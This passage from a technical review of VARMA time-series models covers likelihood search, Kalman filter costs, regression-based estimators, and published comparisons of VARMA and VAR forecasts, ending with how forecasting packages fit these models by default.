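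This conversion mixes the entries of M, so a zero in M does not produce a zero in the coefficient matrix. Fulton's code therefore lets users fix all the autoregressive coefficients or none while it enforces stationarity, and it applies the same rule to the moving-average coefficients. An analyst who wants the zeros of an echelon form has to switch the conversion off. NAG's routine, however, lets users fix individual coefficients.

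### The search

Most programs use a quasi-Newton search. At each step the program computes the gradient, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter. Newton's method divides slope by curvature to get the size of the move. With one parameter, a slope of 4 and a curvature of -2 give a move of 2. Computing the curvature exactly takes a lot of computation, so a quasi-Newton program estimates it from how the gradient changed over previous steps. If the move does not raise the likelihood enough, the program shortens it.

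The search should stop when the gradient is close to zero. In statsmodels, the standard quasi-Newton method (BFGS) stops when the length of the gradient falls below a tolerance. NAG lets users set the accuracy they want in the estimates and considers four decimal places enough for most purposes. It also limits the number of likelihood evaluations. The suggested limit is 40n(n + 5) for n coefficients and means, or 6,000 for a VARMA(1,1) of two series.

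By default, statsmodels allows only 50 iterations of L-BFGS, a variant of BFGS that needs less memory, and this is sometimes too few even for small models. In the statsmodels worked examples *VARMAX models*, a two-series VAR(2) with one external variable did not converge within 50 iterations on 75 quarterly observations, so the example raises the limit to 1,000. Researchers who keep the default may therefore report a baseline that had not converged.

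### Standard errors

The standard errors also come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side of an estimate, the data determine that coefficient precisely. NAG computes the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. By default, statsmodels instead sums products of the gradients from individual time steps, which estimates the same curvature if the model is correct. It also offers standard errors that may stay valid under some kinds of misspecification.

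One of the worked examples is an unrestricted VARMA(1,1) model of quarterly growth in investment and income from 1960 to 1978. The table compares it with a second-order moving-average model of the same data, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect at the next quarter | Φ1 entry | Θ1 entry | Sum | Θ1 entry in the moving-average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment on investment | -0.005 (0.696) | -0.248 (0.706) | -0.253 | -0.249 (0.106) |
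| Income on investment | 0.380 (2.731) | 0.125 (2.980) | 0.505 | 0.480 (0.628) |
| Investment on income | -0.034 (0.278) | 0.089 (0.285) | 0.056 | 0.047 (0.042) |
| Income on income | 0.236 (1.102) | -0.237 (1.137) | -0.002 | -0.069 (0.141) |

The sum of the two entries is the effect of an error one quarter later. In the moving-average model, Θ1 alone measures that effect, and its estimates are close to the sums. The data therefore determine the total effect several times more precisely than how it is divided between Φ1 and Θ1. The likelihood has a ridge like this when a model is almost unidentified, and statsmodels prints an identification warning when a user specifies such a model.

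### How the search fails

A likelihood can have several peaks, especially when the model cannot reproduce the process. Suppose a series follows y(t) = 0.8 y(t-2) + ε(t) and an analyst fits an ARMA(1,1). In a long sample, the likelihood has two equally high peaks, one at φ1 = 0.95 and θ1 = -0.79 and the other at φ1 = -0.95 and θ1 = 0.79. Forecasts from the first peak die out smoothly, while forecasts from the second alternate in sign. Both leave an error variance 2.2 times the true one. Starting the search with both parameters at zero is a bad choice here because that point is a saddle between the peaks, where the slope is almost zero. The search may stop immediately, or chance features of the sample may determine which peak it climbs. Starting from several points and keeping the best result offers some protection but takes several times as much computation.

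Moving-average roots on the unit circle cause a different problem. The exact likelihood of an MA(1) is the same at θ1 and 1/θ1 once the error variance is rescaled. Its slope is therefore zero at θ1 = 1 and θ1 = -1 whatever the data, and in short samples the maximum is often at one of these values. A program that uses the conversion above can never reach them. The conversion needs a = 22 for θ1 = 0.999 and a = 71 for θ1 = 0.9999, so the search moves outwards over an almost flat surface until a stopping rule ends it. NAG returns estimates but no standard errors if the solution is too close to the boundary. Its manual recommends trying another starting point or the conditional likelihood, and then a smaller model.

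Poor starting values can also stop the search at the outset. NAG rejects values outside the stationary or invertible region, and a very poor starting covariance can prevent it from computing an accurate gradient. McElroy, who works on fast estimators for vector moving averages, describes unconstrained maximum likelihood as slow and sensitive to its starting values, but still prefers it wherever it is practical.

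### The EM algorithm

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm avoids gradients by alternating between two steps. The E-step estimates the hidden states from the current parameters, running the Kalman filter forwards and then a smoother backwards so that each estimate also uses later observations. The M-step re-estimates the parameters with a regression that uses these state estimates and allows for their uncertainty. No iteration can lower the likelihood, but progress is often slow near the maximum.

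Ordinary EM does not work with the usual state-space forms of ARMA models. In an MA(1), y(t) = ε(t) + θ1 ε(t-1) holds exactly. The E-step estimates errors that satisfy this equation at the current value of θ1, so regressing y(t) - ε(t) on ε(t-1) returns that same value. NWFSC's *16.6 State-space form of ARMA(p,q) models* explains more generally that the parameters drop out of the likelihood that EM maximises.

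Metaxoglou and Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of VARMA Models Using a State-Space EM Algorithm*, solve this problem with a different layout. According to Düker and colleagues, it replaces the moving-average part with a moving average of hidden shocks plus separate white noise. For example, an MA(1) with θ1 = 0.5 and error variance one has variance 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5 between neighbouring values. The sum v(t) + v(t-1), where v has variance 0.5, plus independent noise of variance 0.25, has the same variance and covariance. Because the observation equation now contains noise, the regression can change the coefficients.

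In Metaxoglou and Smith's simulations, EM converged reliably to the maximum, while gradient-based methods often failed. EM also needed fewer evaluations than common direct-search routines, which compare likelihood values without using gradients. However, every EM iteration still requires filtering the whole sample with the full state.

### What one fit costs for 207 sensors

A VARMA(1,1) fitted to about 24,000 five-minute readings (nearly twelve weeks of data) from the 207 Los Angeles road sensors has 107,226 parameters without constants, made up of 85,698 coefficients and 21,528 variances and covariances. In Fulton's layout, its state has 414 components.

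Most of the filter's computation is for A P A' in the prediction step, which requires two products of 414 × 414 matrices. Each product takes 71 million operations, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Together, the two products take 3.4 × 10^12 operations over the whole sample. The update step adds a little under half that number, which the estimates below leave out.

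A computer that performs 10^11 such operations a second takes 34 seconds for one pass. Computing a numerical gradient requires changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the filter, which takes more than 107,000 passes. The table shows how much two improvements save.

| Method | One filter pass | One gradient | 50 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full filter, numerical gradient | 34 seconds | 42 days | 5.8 years |
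| F(t) constant after 100 steps, numerical gradient | 0.2 seconds | 6.4 hours | 13 days |
| Full filter, analytic gradient | 34 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| F(t) constant after 100 steps, analytic gradient | 0.2 seconds | 1 second | 1 minute |

Once F(t) is constant, each step needs about 300,000 operations instead of 142 million. The times for this case are optimistic, since multiplying a matrix by a vector rarely reaches a computer's full speed. The saving depends on complete data. If each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of its readings, only 12 per cent of time steps have all 207 readings, and F(t) never becomes constant.

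The analytic gradients in the table use reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to train neural networks. It works backwards through the calculation to obtain all the slopes at once, with roughly as much computation as five passes, however many parameters there are. It needs 33 gigabytes of memory to store one state covariance matrix for each time step, unless the program recomputes some of the matrices. By default, statsmodels stops updating the covariance once it has converged, but uses the optimiser's own numerical gradient. An ordinary call to its fitting function therefore corresponds to the second row of the table if the data are complete, and to the first row if gaps keep F(t) from converging.

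Even if the search succeeded, the default method would not give usable standard errors. It sums 24,000 gradient products, so the resulting matrix has rank 24,000 at most, but it would need rank 107,226 to be invertible. The matrix would also take up 92 gigabytes. Forecasts do not need standard errors, but an analyst would have none to help decide which of the 85,698 coefficients to keep.

### Cheaper ways to compute the exact likelihood

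When the model's matrices are constant and the state starts from its stationary distribution, successive covariance matrices differ in a simple way. Write P for the first of them, P(1|0). A further time step without data would leave P unchanged, so the only change comes from the first observation:

P(2|1) - P(1|0) = -A P C' F(1)^-1 C P A'

The right-hand side has rank at most N, regardless of the state's size, and the later differences never exceed that rank. Chandrasekhar recursions therefore update the difference in the factored form W(t) M(t) W(t)', where W(t) has only N columns and M(t) is N × N. Shea's algorithm extends a method of this kind from single series to vectors. With complete data, Shea found it much faster than the general filter, except for an ARMA(2,1) model and a few low-order autoregressions.

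The saving is largest when a model has few series and many lags. The statsmodels documentation reports timings for 469 months of US clothing-price inflation, using a seasonal autoregression with 186 state components. One likelihood evaluation took 85 milliseconds with the recursions and 171 with the ordinary filter. When both methods could stop updating the covariance after it converged, at month 186, the times were 70.5 and 114 milliseconds. For the 207 sensors, the gain would be modest because W(t) would have 207 columns, against 414 in the full matrix. The recursions also cannot be used with missing data or nonstationary levels in the state, two of the main reasons for using a Kalman filter.

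Mauricio (2002), in *An Algorithm for the Exact Likelihood of a Stationary Vector Autoregressive-Moving Average Model*, computes the likelihood without a state-space form by extending a method that Ansley published for single series in 1979. In a VARMA(1,1), y(t) - Φ1 y(t-1) contains only the current and previous errors, so it is uncorrelated with its own values more than one step away. The covariance matrix of the transformed sample is therefore zero except in blocks on and next to the diagonal, and a program can factor it one block at a time. Each step takes on the order of N³ operations, or 9 million for 207 sensors, compared with 142 million for the filter's prediction. Mauricio reports that the algorithm was faster than the best existing methods in many practical cases. According to Düker and colleagues, Jonasson and Ferrando later handled missing data with a related factorisation.

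A filter can also process the readings at each time step one at a time, which replaces the inversion of F(t) with N ordinary divisions. At the second step of the running example, series 1 has an innovation of 0.379 with variance 1.071. The filter uses this innovation to correct the forecast of series 2, whose innovation becomes 1.029 with variance 1.021. The two variances multiply to 1.094, the determinant of F(2), and the likelihood is unchanged. This method can skip a missing reading, but it doesn't speed up the prediction step. It helps most when the state is small relative to the number of series, but here the VARMA(1,1) state is twice that number. In statsmodels, combining this method with Chandrasekhar recursions tends to be slower than the ordinary filter.

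### Estimating by regression

The main obstacle to ordinary regression is that nobody observes the past errors. Regression-based methods estimate them first. The simplest, usually named after Edward Hannan and Jorma Rissanen although James Durbin proposed the idea in 1960, has two steps:

1. Fit a VAR with many lags by least squares and keep its residuals.
2. Regress y(t) on its own p lags and on q lags of those residuals.

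The coefficients in the second regression are the estimates of Φ and Θ. The method works because an invertible VARMA model is also a VAR with infinitely many lags, so the residuals of a long VAR approximate the true errors. Too few lags leave part of the moving average in the residuals, while too many raise the risk of a nonstationary or noninvertible result. *A Comparison of Estimation Methods for Vector Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (Kascha, 2010) sets the number of lags to half the square root of T, which gives five lags for 100 observations. With a moving-average eigenvalue of 0.9, lag 6, the first one omitted, can still have 59 per cent of the weight of lag 1.

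The same rule would give 77 lags for the traffic data, or 15,939 regressors in each equation, so an analyst would use far fewer lags. With ten lags, the two regressions together take about 1.3 × 10^11 operations, 4 per cent of one full pass of the Kalman filter. When a system has many series and a short sample, even the first regression has too many coefficients for plain least squares, so Wilms and colleagues add a penalty to each step.

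The two-step estimator is faster than maximum likelihood but less precise. In a long MA(1) series, its estimate of θ1 has variance 1/T, compared with (1 - θ1²)/T for maximum likelihood. This is a third higher at θ1 = 0.5 and more than five times as high at θ1 = 0.9. The estimator loses precision because its second regression treats the past errors as fixed data, although they would change if θ1 changed.

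Hannan and Kavalieris added a third step in 1984 to correct for this. It recomputes the errors from the two-step coefficients, works out how each error would respond to a small change in each coefficient, and uses those responses as regressors to adjust the estimates. This is equivalent to one iteration towards the maximum of the conditional likelihood. With Gaussian errors, it matches the precision of maximum likelihood in large samples.

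Two other methods modify the second regression. Generalised least squares accounts for the correlation over time in the regression's disturbances, which arises because the residuals only approximate the errors. Dufour and Jouini (2013) note that one version of this method is equivalent to maximum likelihood in large samples but substantially biased in finite ones. Iterated least squares recomputes the residuals from the latest coefficients and repeats the regression until the coefficients stop changing. Dias and Kapetanios extend this method to large systems in *Estimation and Forecasting in Vector Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Rich Datasets*.

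### Kascha's comparison

Kascha tested these four methods in a 2012 simulation study in *Econometric Reviews*. He used four stationary processes, two with two series, one with three and one with five. Each had five variants, in which he changed the autoregressive or moving-average eigenvalues, usually to 0.9 or -0.9. For each variant he simulated 1,000 samples of 100 observations. He also tried 200 observations and found similar results.

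Kascha gave every method the true Kronecker indices. He compared them with exact maximum likelihood and with VARs whose lag lengths he chose by AIC and BIC. The likelihood search started from the true parameter values, so its results show how well maximum likelihood can do when starting values are not a problem. Kascha calls it a benchmark rather than a realistic alternative.

The regression methods differed greatly in how often they failed. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of failed samples among the five variants of each process. A failure means a nonstationary estimate for the first three methods, and a search that had not converged after 500 rounds for iterated least squares.

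| Process | Two-step | Three-step | Generalised least squares | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two series, indices 2 and 1 | 0–2.5 | 14.2–20.3 | 0–0.3 | 6.3–81.5 |
| Two series, indices 0 and 2 | 0–0.2 | 1.1–8.5 | 0 | 3.8–30.9 |
| Three series, all indices 1 | 0 | 0.2–1.2 | 0–0.1 | 0.8–4.1 |
| Five series, all indices 1 | 0–0.1 | 0.4–2.1 | 0–0.6 | 0.4–2.6 |

Failures did not increase with the number of series. The worst results came from the first process, a small model with unequal indices. Iterated least squares failed there in 76.2 per cent of samples when the moving-average eigenvalue was 0.9 and in 81.5 per cent when it was -0.9. The three-step method failed in at least 14 per cent of samples even when all the eigenvalues were moderate or small.

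Despite these failures, Kascha judged the three-step method the best of the four overall. Its advantage in estimating coefficients was clearest for the three-series and five-series processes. Generalised least squares rarely failed, but it gave the least accurate coefficients for the five-series process. When a method failed, Kascha substituted the two-step estimate, so up to a fifth of the three-step results for the first process are two-step results. This makes the three-step method's accuracy on that process hard to interpret.

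The methods differed much less in their forecast errors one and four steps ahead than in their coefficient errors. Maximum likelihood gave better forecasts than every regression method in all but one case, though usually by little. The VARMA methods also forecast better than the VARs for every process except the first. Kascha points out that this comparison favours the VARMA models, because they were given the true orders while the VAR orders had to be chosen from 100 observations. The differences between methods were larger for impulse responses (the effects of one shock over time), particularly four steps after the shock.

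An analyst who only needs forecasts therefore loses little by using regression, provided that the program checks each estimate for stationarity and has a fallback. The three-step estimate can also start a likelihood search when there are few enough series to run one. Kascha concluded that no VARMA estimator was yet reliable, accurate and fast, and expected such an estimator to be close to a robust form of maximum likelihood.

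## Whether moving-average terms improve forecasts

Estimating a VAR takes only one least-squares regression per series, while estimating a VARMA requires identifying restrictions and an iterative search. For a forecaster, the extra work is worthwhile only if the moving-average terms reduce forecast errors. In most published comparisons they do, but usually only modestly, and many of the comparisons use VARs estimated without shrinkage, which pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero.

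### What a long VAR gives up

Besides aggregation and omitted series, economists have another reason to expect moving-average terms. Düker and colleagues note that linearised DSGE models, the theoretical models of whole economies that many central banks use, imply VARMA processes for the observed series. But Yao, Kam and Vahid (2023), in *VAR(MA), What is it Good For?*, find that neither a VAR nor a VARMA is a suitable guide to the underlying economy when a DSGE model generated the data. Their concern is identifying economic shocks, however, and a model that fails at that can still forecast well.

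A VAR with enough lags can approximate any invertible VARMA as closely as desired, which is the main argument against VARMA models. But in a VAR of N series, each lag adds N coefficients to every equation, and with T observations, errors in estimating those coefficients raise the variance of the one-step forecast error by a fraction of roughly N/T. With three series and 300 observations, that is 1 per cent per lag.

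Suppose each of the three series is a first-order moving average of its own errors, with the same θ1. The table shows the percentage by which the VAR's one-step forecast-error variance exceeds the variance of those errors.

| Lags in the VAR | θ1 = 0.5, from omitted lags | θ1 = 0.5, total | θ1 = 0.9, from omitted lags | θ1 = 0.9, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
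| 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

A model with one moving-average lag and no autoregressive terms would have an excess of about 1 per cent, and a VARMA(1,1) about 2 per cent. The VARMA(1,1) therefore beats the best VAR by only about one percentage point when θ1 = 0.5, but by about nine when θ1 = 0.9. With 3,000 observations, the best VARs come within 0.5 and 2.1 per cent of the ideal in the two cases, so moving-average terms can add little. If the true process is a VAR(1), the VARMA(1,1) loses about one point by estimating unnecessary terms.

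These figures apply when the analyst knows the VARMA orders and the likelihood search succeeds. Wrong orders or a failed search can cancel a gain of one or two points. The comparison is also with a VAR fitted by plain least squares. A Bayesian VAR is harder for a VARMA to beat because it shrinks its coefficients, often more strongly at distant lags, so it can include many lags that each add less than 1 per cent to the forecast error.

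### Fifty systems of three series

The best-known comparison on real data, *VARMA versus VAR for Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos and Vahid, 2008), concludes that forecasters have no compelling reason to restrict themselves to VARs. Athanasopoulos and Vahid formed 50 three-series systems from 40 monthly US macroeconomic series, which run from 1959 to 1998 and cover eight categories of economic activity. They fitted models to the first 300 months and used the remaining 180 to test forecasts from 1 to 15 months ahead.

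Athanasopoulos and Vahid specified each VARMA with scalar component models. They compared it with two VARs, one with a lag length chosen by AIC and the other by BIC, which penalises extra lags more heavily. They also tested a version of each VAR with restrictions on its coefficients.

They measured the gain by dividing the determinant of the VAR's matrix of mean squared forecast errors by the VARMA's for each system, then averaging the ratios over the 50 systems. The scale on their charts runs from 1.05 to 1.20, which suggests that the VAR's determinant was on average about 5 to 20 per cent larger. This overstates the gain for any one series, because the determinant combines the errors of three. If all three series improved equally, the VAR's error variance for each would be 1.6 to 6.3 per cent higher, and its RMSE 0.8 to 3.1 per cent higher. Averaging ratios also slightly favours the VARMA.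 For example, ratios of 1.25 and 0.8 cancel out, but their average is 1.025.

They also used the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether differences in the sum of the three mean squared forecast errors were larger than chance would explain. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of systems in which the VARMA was significantly better at the 5 per cent level, and the second is the percentage in which it was significantly worse.

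| Competitor | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 8 | h = 12 | h = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, lags chosen by AIC | 24 / 14 | 16 / 0 | 14 / 4 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| VAR, lags chosen by BIC | 24 / 12 | 10 / 10 | 12 / 8 | 12 / 4 | 12 / 2 |
| Restricted VAR, AIC | 34 / 12 | 14 / 0 | 14 / 2 | 12 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Restricted VAR, BIC | 32 / 14 | 10 / 8 | 12 / 6 | 10 / 6 | 10 / 2 |

The VARMA outperforms the VARs more often than it underperforms them, but in most systems the difference is not significant. One month ahead, it was significantly better than the AIC-based VAR in 12 systems and significantly worse in 7. Four months ahead, it was significantly better than the BIC-based VAR in 5 systems and significantly worse in 5. The 50 systems have 150 places filled from only 40 series, so each series appears nearly four times on average and the tests are not independent. In a thesis abstract, Athanasopoulos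 describes the VARMA's performance as superior at every horizon and on every error measure. That may be true of the averages, but the significance tests support a weaker conclusion.

### Testing why the VARMA models won

Athanasopoulos and Vahid used a simulation to find where the advantage came from. They started from a restricted VARMA(2,1) fitted to quarterly US data on GDP growth, inflation, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the gap between that rate and the ten-year government bond yield. This model had 22 free coefficients, only three of them on past errors, compared with 32 in an unrestricted VAR(2) and 48 in an unrestricted VARMA(2,1).

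They generated 100 artificial datasets from this model. For each dataset, they estimated a VARMA(2,1) and two VARs from 164 observations and tested forecasts up to 12 quarters ahead on another 42. They then repeated the exercise, changing one feature of the process at a time. The variants had no moving-average part, two or three strong moving-average components, three weak ones, or weaker autoregressive dynamics.

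From these experiments, Athanasopoulos and Vahid concluded that finite-order VARs cannot approximate moving-average components well. The design favours the VARMA, however, because the VARMA had the correct orders while the VAR lag lengths had to be chosen from the data, as in Kascha's simulations. A forecaster who has to find the VARMA orders may therefore gain less than these experiments suggest. According to Athanasopoulos and Vahid, an echelon-form study gave similar results on real data, so the advantage does not seem to depend on one method of identification.

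### Estimating systems of up to 52 series

Dias and Kapetanios extend the comparison to much larger systems, using iterated least squares. Their program recomputes the residuals and repeats the regression until the residuals almost stop changing. If this takes more than 1,000 rounds, it uses the two-step estimate instead.

In a long MA(1) series, the estimate after each round is

θ_new = θ1 / [1 + (θ1 - θ_old)² / (1 - θ_old²)]

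If θ1 is 0.5 and the search starts at zero, the successive estimates are 0.400, 0.494 and 0.500. Dias and Kapetanios prove that the estimator is consistent if each round brings nearby estimates closer to the true values. They find that this condition fails for some processes whose autoregressive and moving-average eigenvalues have opposite signs and are close to one in absolute value. In a single series, the two parts of the model can nearly cancel in such cases.

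Dias and Kapetanios compare iterated least squares with maximum likelihood in simulations with three series and samples of 50 to 400 observations. Maximum likelihood was best when all the eigenvalues were 0.5. Iterated least squares was best in a harder process with some eigenvalues near zero and others as high as 0.9, but only in samples where it converged. Even after they added repairs for unstable and non-invertible estimates, it converged in only 53 per cent of samples of 50 observations and 82 per cent of samples of 400. They scored each estimator only on the samples where it succeeded, so the scores do not account for these failures.

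For larger systems, they compared iterated least squares only with other regression methods, using 400 observations and restricted models with the correct Kronecker indices. The table shows the ratio of the typical coefficient error to that of the two-step estimator in models with one nonzero index, so values below one mean a smaller error.

| Number of series | Iterated least squares | Three-step estimator |
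|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The three-step estimator is better for 10 and 20 series, and the iterated estimator is better for 40 and 52. The abstract's statement that iterated least squares outperforms maximum likelihood therefore depends on the results for the smaller systems.

### Forecasts from the larger systems

Dias and Kapetanios forecast US industrial production, the federal funds rate and consumer price inflation using systems of 3, 10, 20, 40 and 52 monthly series from 1959 to 2003. They refit every model on a moving window of 400 months and make 115 forecasts at each of six horizons from 1 to 12 months. The competing models are single-series AR(1) and ARMA(1,1) models, an ordinary VAR, three Bayesian VARs and two factor models, which condense many series into a few common components before forecasting.

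They tried eight VARMA specifications. Six fix the number of nonzero Kronecker indices at between one and six, and two choose the indices from the data. Up to six months ahead, at least one of the eight had the lowest error of all the models in 63 per cent of cases. But a forecaster has to pick a specification in advance, so the next table also shows two individual specifications, the one with a single nonzero index and one that chooses its indices by Poskitt's regression procedure. It gives the percentage of cases in which the VARMA beat all three Bayesian VARs, averaged over the six horizons.

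| Number of series | Best of eight VARMAs | One nonzero index | Indices chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89 | 78 | 39 |
| 10 | 86 | 61 | 32 |
| 20 | 89 | 58 | 51 |
| 40 | 82 | 50 | 61 |
| 52 | 72 | 50 | 22 |

The first column exaggerates the advantage of VARMA models because the winner is chosen after the results are known. In the other two columns, a single VARMA model has to beat the best of three opponents, so 50 per cent is a respectable score. The rows for 3 and 52 series are especially uncertain because each horizon contributes only three cases, one for each forecast variable. All the figures count wins regardless of their margin.

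The ordinary VAR was a weak benchmark in the largest systems. With 52 series, even a one-lag VAR requires estimating 52 coefficients per equation from 400 observations, and the VARMAs beat it every time. Factor models were a much stronger benchmark. For forecasts nine months ahead, at least one VARMA beat both factor models in at most a third of cases at any system size. Dias and Kapetanios rate factor models best overall for the full set of 52 series.

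It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the moving-average terms. With one nonzero Kronecker index, a single number summarises everything in the past that matters for the forecasts, and all 52 forecasts are fixed multiples of it. The model has only 104 free coefficients, against 2,704 in an unrestricted VAR(1). The gain could come mainly from this restriction, which makes the model resemble a one-factor model. The comparison does not include a VAR with the same restriction, which would help to separate the two effects.

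The choice of estimator mattered more here than in Kascha's small systems. For 52 series and the specifications with fixed indices, iterated least squares reduced mean squared forecast errors one to three months ahead by an average of 33 per cent relative to Dufour and Jouini's estimator and 54 per cent relative to the three-step estimator. Poor forecasts from a large VARMA may therefore be due to how it was estimated.

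Moving-average terms can also improve forecasts from factor models. Dufour and Stevanovic (2013) show that factors extracted from many series generally follow a VARMA process rather than a finite-order VAR. On large US and Canadian monthly datasets, factor models with VARMA dynamics forecast several key economic variables better than standard factor models did.

### Density forecasts and changing volatility

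The comparisons so far evaluate single predicted values. A density forecast gives a probability distribution, so its score also depends on how well the model estimates the uncertainty in its forecasts. *Efficient Estimation of Bayesian VARMAs with Time-Varying Coefficients* (Chan and Eisenstat, 2017) compares density forecasts of US inflation and GDP growth from 1975 to 2011. The models differ in whether they include a moving-average lag, whether the error variances change over time (stochastic volatility) and whether the coefficients drift.

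A model's score is the log of the density it gave to each actual outcome, summed over the test period, so higher is better. The table shows joint scores for models with two autoregressive lags, minus the score of a random walk.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 114.5 | 117.7 | 118.0 |
| VARMA | 114.7 | 118.4 | 119.7 |
| VAR, changing volatility | 144.3 | 142.3 | 144.2 |
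| VARMA, changing volatility | 161.3 | 142.0 | 153.9 |
| VARMA, changing volatility and moving-average coefficients | 161.9 | 141.7 | 154.4 |
| VAR, changing volatility and autoregressive coefficients | 157.5 | 151.7 | 158.6 |
| VARMA, changing volatility and all coefficients | 158.6 | 137.3 | 151.2 |

With constant volatility, the moving-average lag barely improves forecasts one quarter ahead. It helps more when the VAR has too few lags, raising the score from 99.9 to 109.2 in models with one autoregressive lag. That gain comes entirely from the inflation forecasts, and the GDP score falls slightly.

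With changing volatility, the moving-average lag adds 17 points one quarter ahead. Over about 148 quarters, the VARMA therefore gave the actual outcome a density about 12 per cent higher on average. Some of the gain may come from the VARMA splitting its errors into a part with changing variance and a part with constant variance. At two and three quarters ahead, the VAR with drifting coefficients scores higher than any VARMA in the table. Allowing the autoregressive coefficients to drift helps the VAR but slightly hurts the VARMA, so drifting coefficients and the moving-average lag may partly capture the same changes in the data.

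Chan and Eisenstat report in a footnote that the VARMAs and the corresponding VARs give similar point forecasts. Their results support using moving-average terms to estimate the risk of unusual inflation a quarter ahead, but give little reason to expect a lower RMSE. Athanasopoulos and Vahid found that VARMAs gave better point forecasts than VARs, but their VARs had no shrinkage. Chan and Eisenstat give the autoregressive coefficients in both models broadly similar priors, so their comparison better isolates the effect of the moving-average terms.

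### Recent comparisons

Paulin and Elvira extend the evidence beyond macroeconomics with data on retail demand, weather and air quality. Their VARMA estimators matched or beat ordinary and Bayesian VARs, separate ARMA models and a sparse VARMA. The estimators use priors that shrink the coefficients, with separate settings for a series' effect on itself and its effects on other series, so shrinkage is not an advantage unique to the Bayesian VAR.

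One estimation method makes larger VARMA systems practical by cutting off the model's infinite VAR form after a fixed number of lags. The sum of squared forecast errors then depends on the data only through sums of products of observations at different lags. A program computes these sums once, so the time taken by each step of the search for the best coefficients does not depend on the length of the series. The long VAR form adds no free parameters because the search is still over the VARMA coefficients.

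In simulations with 10 to 40 series, the estimators' forecast errors were close to those the true parameters would give. A standard program for conditional maximum likelihood returned non-invertible models whose forecasts diverged. The estimation caused this failure, but a forecaster who tried only that program might conclude that VARMA models do not work at this size. In the retail-demand test, the models could use the observed path of prices. Paulin and Elvira found that prices and moving-average dynamics together were decisive, so the test does not isolate the contribution of the moving-average terms.

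Recent macroeconomic studies mostly use baselines other than VARMA models. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) starts with Bayesian VARs and factor models because earlier work found that they forecast particularly well, and adds neural networks and regression trees. *MACROCAST* (2026) compares a Bayesian VAR, a factor model and three pretrained neural networks with an AR(1). One of the networks is trained further at each forecast date on artificial data from econometric models, which are fitted only to the data available at that date. None of the five models is a VARMA, so the study does not show whether moving-average terms would improve on its Bayesian VAR or narrow any gap with the networks.

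## Running a classical model in a deep-learning benchmark

Economists usually score a few hundred forecasts and can refit their models before each one, as Dias and Kapetanios did. In deep-learning benchmarks, researchers train a model once and score thousands of its forecasts. They can evaluate a classical model the same way, but its score then depends heavily on software defaults and on choices made for neural networks.

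### The test protocol

Researchers first split the data in time order, which keeps information from the test period out of training (*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025). Typically, 70 per cent is for training, 10 per cent for validation (choosing settings such as the number of lags) and 20 per cent for testing. They then cut each part into overlapping windows. Each window consists of a look-back segment, which the model takes as input, followed by a target segment, which it forecasts (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, 2025). In tests of long-term forecasting, the target segment is usually 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps long.

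Weather, a common test dataset, has 21 meteorological variables recorded every ten minutes over 52,696 steps. Its test part has 10,539 steps and therefore 10,444 target segments of 96 steps, each starting one step after the previous one. The benchmark measures errors in units of each variable's standard deviation, then averages the squared or absolute errors over all segments, steps and variables. A single MSE averages about 21 million squared errors, which are far from independent because neighbouring segments share 95 of their 96 steps.

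### Running the filter over the test period

A Kalman-fitted model can follow this protocol in four steps:

1. Estimate each candidate model on the training data and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
2. Hold its parameters fixed and run the filter up to the first forecast origin.
3. Repeat the prediction step h times without updates and store the h forecasts.
4. Update the state with the next observation, which moves the origin forward by one step, and return to step 3.

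In the running example, the forecasts for the third time step were 101.015 and 50.597. If the series then reach 102 and 50, the innovation is (0.985, -0.597). The filter updates the state, revising the carry-over to (-0.599, 0.236), and leaves the parameters unchanged. The new forecasts are 101.40 and 50.24 at every horizon, so a benchmark with h = 96 would compare this one pair with each of the next 96 observations.

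Statsmodels has several methods for running a fitted model on new data. Append filters the old and new data together, extend filters only the new data, and apply runs the model on any other dataset. According to the notebook.community tutorial *Forecasting in statsmodels*, append and extend can produce the same forecasts, and append does not refit the parameters unless the user asks it to. The choice affects computing time. With two years of hourly data and a 24-hour horizon, the test period has 3,481 forecast origins. Calling append at each origin would filter about 55 million time steps, while extend would filter about 3,500.

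Holding the parameters fixed treats the classical model like a trained network but removes one of its practical advantages. A small VAR takes seconds to refit, so a forecaster could update it daily as conditions change.

### What the packages fit by default

Darts, a Python forecasting library, has a VARIMA class that differences the data if the user sets d = 1, then calls VARMAX, the vector ARMA class in statsmodels. The class does not allow d above 1 because the optimiser often fails to give stable predictions at higher values. The Python package tslearn and the R package fable also offer models named VARIMA.

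| Model | Default orders | Choice of orders | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darts VARIMA | p = 1, d = 0, q = 0 | by the user | none |
| statsmodels VARMAX | p = 1, q = 0 | by the user | none, with a warning for full VARMA models |
| tslearn VARIMA | p = 1, d = 0, q = 0 | by the user, or with a separate AutoVARIMA class | none mentioned |
| fable *VARIMA* | p and q from 0 to 5, d from 0 to 2 | information criterion for p and q, stationarity tests for d | Kronecker indices |

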